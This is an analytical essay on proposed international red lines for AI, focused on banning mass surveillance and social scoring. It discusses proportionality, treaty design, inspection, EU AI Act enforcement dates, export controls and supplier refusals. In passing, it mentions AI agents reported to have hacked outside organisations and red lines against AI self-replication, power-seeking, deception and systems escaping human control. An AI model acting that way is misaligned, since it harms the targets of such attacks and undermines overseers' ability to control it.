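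The next administration disagreed. A year before his 2026 remarks against "global governance", Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected "centralized control" of AI by international bodies (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). This position allows for a law like Texas's but leaves very little room for a treaty enforced by an international body.

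### An absolute ban and the proportionality test

Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) separates harms that better design or oversight can reduce from harms inherent in a system's purpose, for which no safeguard is sufficient. It reserves red lines for the inherent harms, and its examples include biometric mass surveillance and social scoring. Human rights law already requires states to restrict practices that they cannot show to be lawful, necessary and proportionate, so the organisation argues that red lines are not radical and "simply apply that same logic to AI".

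A red line prohibits every interference with privacy it covers, including those a proportionality test would allow. If a surveillance programme would fail the test anyway, the ban forbids nothing new. If the programme would pass, the ban forbids something that human rights law allows, and Global Partners Digital's claim that the ban creates no new obligations is wrong.

One reply is that some practices fail the test every time, so there is no point in repeating it. A ban would spare victims a wait like that of Glukhin, the Moscow metro protester, who was arrested in 2019 and did not get his judgment until 2023. The 2024 UN resolution similarly condemns systems that nobody could operate lawfully. The UN human rights office seems to have reasoned the same way in 2021, when it sought a ban on social scoring by governments but only a moratorium on biometric recognition.

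This reply works only if the definition is narrow. A ban on any AI system that identifies people in public places would cover a three-hour search for a kidnapped child. That search would probably pass the test, so the practice doesn't always fail it.

A ban could cover only systems that permanently identify everyone in a city's public places and keep all the records, whatever the purpose. A court would be very unlikely to accept such a system. But a government could escape the ban by deleting the records after a year or leaving out one district. Drafters could widen the definition to prevent this, but a wide enough definition would also cover programmes that the European Court of Human Rights accepts.

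Social scoring avoids the problem, because the Texas definition, like the EU's, has a proportionality test built in.

Supporters could instead admit that a broad ban will sometimes forbid a justified use, and argue that its benefits outweigh that harm. A proportionality test needs independent judges and someone who finds out about the surveillance and dares to complain. If surveillance weakens opposition, those conditions are least likely to hold where people need them most. Randolph and Rotenberg make a related comparison with product safety, where US regulators banned lawn darts in 1988 after a few deaths instead of waiting for more. However, surveillance can have important uses that lawn darts don't, such as finding a missing child. A government that ignores its own judges may well ignore the ban too.

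### Rights and catastrophes in one treaty

Gabriel Wang, a data scientist at AI4NGO, which helps civil society groups use AI, wants a single treaty. In the CIVICUS interview *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, he says it should include a list of prohibited uses and behaviours, a way to audit compliance and an independent oversight body. His examples include social scoring and mass surveillance, as well as nuclear command and AI systems that help make weapons of mass destruction. Christabel Randolph and Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, likewise support both prohibitions based on fundamental rights, which they call a good starting point, and a duty to shut down systems that humans no longer control.

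Others have drawn up narrower lists. Global Partners Digital bases its red lines entirely on human rights law and stresses harms that are already happening. Its examples also include predictive policing and manipulative systems, but not biological weapons or loss of control. The International Dialogues on AI Safety is a series of meetings convened by scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Its 2024 Beijing statement set red lines on self-replication, power-seeking, weapons development, cyberattacks and deception, but not on surveillance. Neither group was arguing against a joint treaty, and Bengio later signed the Global Call.

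A joint treaty would attract human rights organisations that might not campaign for one on bioweapons alone, and the two sets of rules could share an oversight body. Separate agreements might win more signatories, because a government with a large surveillance programme may still want protection from another country's engineered virus but could refuse a joint treaty to keep the programme. The rules also bind different groups, since limits on self-replication or weapons advice apply mainly to a small number of AI developers, while a surveillance ban applies to police forces and ministries everywhere.

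The campaign's supporters suggest that an agreement could be a framework convention, which sets out general principles and leaves the details to later protocols. The 1980 UN convention on certain conventional weapons has a similar structure, and states that join it must accept at least two of its protocols but may refuse the others. Under an AI treaty like that, a government could accept the protocol on bioweapons and refuse the one on surveillance. More states would probably join, but the surveillance ban would no longer be universal, and the governments it is meant to restrain would be the most likely to refuse it.

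## Whether the ban could be enforced

A government that accepts a ban on AI surveillance still controls its police and intelligence services, and often its regulators too. Whether the ban works therefore depends on who can check that government and what evidence they can get.

### The campaign's three levels of enforcement

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* accepts that no single authority governs AI worldwide, so it proposes combining three levels of enforcement. A treaty would harmonise the rules, so that companies could not escape them by moving abroad. National governments would turn the treaty into domestic law and create regulators to license advanced AI systems, audit them and punish violations. An international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, would check that AI systems from any company or country comply.

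This scheme suits rules for AI developers better than it suits a surveillance ban. An interior ministry can't move to a country with laxer rules, as a company might. Licensing advanced systems would also miss many surveillance tools, because police used face-matching software long before today's most capable models existed.

The more serious difficulty is that the likely violator is often the government that would have to enforce the ban. A ministry that wants to watch protesters may be able to choose the regulator, cut its budget or exempt the police by statute. Independent institutions can sometimes prevent this. A Dutch court ruled against its own government over the SyRI fraud system. *Tilsyn stengte KI-system hos dansk politis e-tjeneste* (Støyva, 2026) reports that a Danish oversight body shut down an AI system at PET, the police intelligence service. The Danish case was about security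 problems in the system, not unlawful surveillance, but it shows that an outside body can have enough power over a secret service to shut down its software.

In a country whose courts and regulators follow the ruling party's wishes, only other governments and international inspectors could enforce the ban. Those governments could complain under the treaty, but they have little to gain from a quarrel over how a state treats its own residents, so the inspectors would have to do most of the enforcement.

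### What inspectors could look for

The campaign's organisers cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the convention's verification body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), signed the Global Call. The OPCW has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Its inspectors could measure a stockpile, watch workers destroy it and subtract the amount from the state's declared total.

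The ban applies to how AI surveillance is used, so inspectors would have no stockpile to look for. The same cameras and face-matching software can serve both lawful and unlawful purposes. For example, police might search a railway station for a kidnapped child with a judge's approval, then replace the child's photograph with those of 500 trade union members. Examining the cameras or testing the software would not reveal the breach, because both work the same way whether or not the search is lawful. An inspector would need the records of the watchlist and the searches.

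Inspecting the system is more useful for detecting social scoring. If a welfare agency's fraud model takes the nationality of a claimant's spouse as an input, an inspector has grounds for suspicion before seeing any scores. But the EU definition also depends on what officials do with the scores, which an inspector can't learn from the model.

The chemical weapons comparison is a little more favourable to the ban than the stockpile figures suggest, because that convention also covers ordinary materials. Chlorine, for example, is legal for treating water but illegal as a weapon. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile. In 2023, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that its air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018. So inspectors can sometimes show that a legal material was used illegally. But they had gas cylinders, samples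 and witnesses in that case, whereas people who walk past a camera usually don't know whether software searched for their faces.

Prison inspection may be a better model. Under the Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture, a UN committee can visit places of detention in participating states and interview prisoners in private. Its members examine conduct rather than materials, and the suspected violator is the government. A similar committee could visit police control rooms, read search logs and question operators, but it would need more cooperation than some governments give, even some democratic ones. The UN committee called off its visit to Australia in 2023 because it could not get full access to places of detention, and intelligence agencies would presumably allow less access than prisons do.

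Such a committee could draw on several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase contracts | Which agency bought face recognition, when and from whom | How the agency uses it, and any secret or in-house system |
| Search logs | Who ran a search, when, and against which watchlist | Systems that the agency has not disclosed |
| Court orders | Which searches a judge approved | Searches that police ran without asking |
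| Decisions sent to individuals | The penalty that followed a social score | Surveillance that leads to no decision |
| Whistleblower reports | Programmes that leave no public record | Anything insiders are afraid to report |

Government contracts can be available even in authoritarian states. *AI-tocracy*, a study of China, is based on thousands of them. But a government that expected inspectors to read its contracts could stop publishing them, and a contract proves only that an agency has the technology.

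Logs and court orders are more useful together. If a log contains 400 live face searches and judges approved 30, police have 370 searches to explain. The AI Act provides for some of the records this comparison needs. Police must notify regulators each time they use live face recognition, and the Act's high-risk rules require biometric identification systems to record when someone used them and which database they searched. But EU legislators have postponed the main high-risk rules for such systems to 2 December 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Until then, police who keep no such log may not be breaking the Act.

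### Fines and the EU's starting date

The EU is the best source of practical experience, since Article 5 of the AI Act is binding law in 27 countries. The maximum fine for breaking it is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

Fines based on turnover should worry a company, but a police force has no turnover. Article 99(8) of the EU's AI Act lets each member state decide how far regulators may fine its public authorities. A government could therefore exempt its police and welfare agencies from fines, though the ban would still apply to them and a regulator could still order them to stop. The maximum fine for the EU's own institutions is €1.5 million.

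Sources differ on when regulators could begin to enforce Article 5. The Future of Privacy Forum gives 2 August 2025 and found no announced action on social scoring when it wrote in 2026. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026) gives 2 August 2026.

Article 113 of the EU AI Act sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, with exceptions. The bans began in February 2025, and the chapters on governance and penalties in August 2025. The chapter on market surveillance, which contains the regulators' powers to investigate, is not among the exceptions. Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* (2025) therefore concluded that regulators would probably have to wait until August 2026 to use those powers. On the firm's reading, the penalties chapter started early so that governments would write their rules on fines in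 time. The amended text, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, keeps this arrangement.

The Commission's date is therefore correct for the investigation powers in the Act itself. But a country could start earlier under its own law, and Denmark did. Olsen, Denmark's digital minister, presented a bill to give three Danish bodies the powers they needed to supervise the bans (*Skriftlig fremsættelse*, 2025). The law took effect on 2 August 2025, according to Lex Mundi's *AI Legislative Guide*.

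### What regulators have done so far

Most regulators had no power to investigate until August 2026, so the lack of cases before then is poor evidence that the ban doesn't work. The European Commission's May 2026 review, in which member states reported a lack of practical experience and concrete cases, is poor evidence for the same reason. The review also cites a meeting of officials about the bans that took place in May 2025, only three months after the bans began.

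The review's findings on preparation are more worrying. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check products and AI systems. In May 2026 the Commission reported that they were still doing so. When the investigation powers took effect, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) again stressed that effective enforcement would depend on governments designating these authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

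Even with every regulator in place, enforcement would be divided among many bodies. The Commission's AI Office enforces the bans when one company makes both the AI system and its underlying general-purpose model, and when the AI is built into one of the largest online platforms or search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers EU institutions. National authorities handle everything else, including most police forces and welfare agencies. Some countries divide the work further. An Irish bill published in February 2026 would split the bans among at least four bodies, including the central bank and the media regulator. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the rules to apply unevenly as a result.

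The clearest sign of activity since August comes from Denmark, where the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) announced its first completed inspections in September 2026. The industries it inspected included telemarketing, according to *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). The agency is also responsible for the bans on social scoring and untargeted face scraping, according to its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. But telemarketing companies are more obvious suspects for manipulating customers, which Article 5 also forbids, than for scoring citizens. As of early December, no regulator seems to have announced a penalty for social scoring or prohibited face recognition.

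The AI Office has been focused on other matters. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Results may take a while. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies and uses its formal powers if those fail. Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (2026) describes draft rules that would give the office five years to impose a fine. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

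The AI Office has also opened two online channels, one for complaints about the AI providers it supervises and one for whistleblowers who work with providers. Neither is meant for a police officer who sees colleagues run an illegal face search. The officer could complain to the national regulator, as anyone can, but governments have been slow to build that part of the system.

### UNESCO reports and the Council of Europe treaty

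Outside the EU, the existing instruments are weaker. UNESCO's constitution requires member states to report on what they have done about its recommendations, and the 2021 Recommendation also asks them to monitor their own AI policies. These reports can show which governments have passed an AI law or created an ethics body, but they are poor evidence about surveillance, because governments write them about themselves and UNESCO cannot inspect or punish them. A state with face recognition on every main street could report that it does no mass surveillance, because UNESCO never defined the term.

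The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature on 5 September 2024, binds only states that ratify it. It takes effect only after five have done so, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* therefore overstate the effect of a signature when they describe the convention's rules as binding on its signatories.

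The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI requires states that ratify it to assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or ban. They can decide that none do, so ratifying the convention does not commit a state to banning social scoring or mass surveillance. States also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although these must still comply with international human rights law. Intelligence agencies are therefore largely exempt from the convention, as they are from the EU's AI Act. The parties report to one another at a conference, and no inspectors check what they report.

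### Export controls

The seller's government enforces export controls, so they don't need the cooperation of the government that wants to do the surveillance. In principle, this avoids the main weakness of national enforcement.

Article 5 does not seem to stop EU companies from exporting AI systems that it bans in the EU. It covers placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that "placing on the market" means the EU market, and that "putting into service" means supplying a system for use in the EU. A French company that built a social scoring system for a ministry outside the EU, for use only there, would probably fall outside all three.

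The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or security uses, fills part of this gap. Exporters need a licence for certain listed surveillance products, and for an unlisted cyber-surveillance product if the authorities warn them that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. But the regulation defines cyber-surveillance products as those specially designed for covert surveillance through data from information and telecommunication systems. This definition fits spyware well, but it fits openly installed street cameras poorly and software that scores benefit claimants even less.

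In October 2019 the United States put Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese technology firms on a trade blacklist over their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. American companies now need a licence to sell them controlled parts and software. This can make the firms' products harder to build, but it does not forbid the firms from selling them to other governments. Since companies in many countries export surveillance AI, a buyer that one country refuses can often try another. Export controls would work better if all the main exporters joined, which would require China to restrict its own industry.

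### Companies as enforcers

A supplier may hear about a planned use before any regulator does, and it can refuse to sell. Under the Commission's guidelines on Article 5, suppliers are already expected to do this to some extent. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that AI providers have a responsibility not to sell systems that are "reasonably likely" to behave or be used in a prohibited way.

Anthropic tried to hold the Pentagon to the company's limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the government refused to accept any restrictions, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier it considers a danger to its systems.

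The courts have since issued conflicting rulings, which the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

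That reasoning makes it harder to rely on companies to enforce red lines. To hold a customer to a limit, a supplier needs some continuing influence over its product, for instance through safeguards in the model. If a government may treat this influence as grounds for excluding the supplier, companies have a strong reason to give it up or never ask for it.

Anthropic's limit was also narrower than the proposed ban. It covered surveillance of Americans but not of foreigners, and it applied only to one company's products. A government that dislikes one supplier's conditions can look for another supplier, or download a publicly available open-weight model and run it without asking the developer. Companies can also change their own rules, especially when a large contract depends on it.

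The refusal did make a disagreement over military surveillance public while it was still about future use, which formal enforcement often fails to do. A treaty could build on this by requiring suppliers to refuse prohibited uses and forbidding governments to punish them for it. Suppliers could then cite a legal duty instead of each bargaining alone, but they would still need a court willing to uphold that duty against the government.
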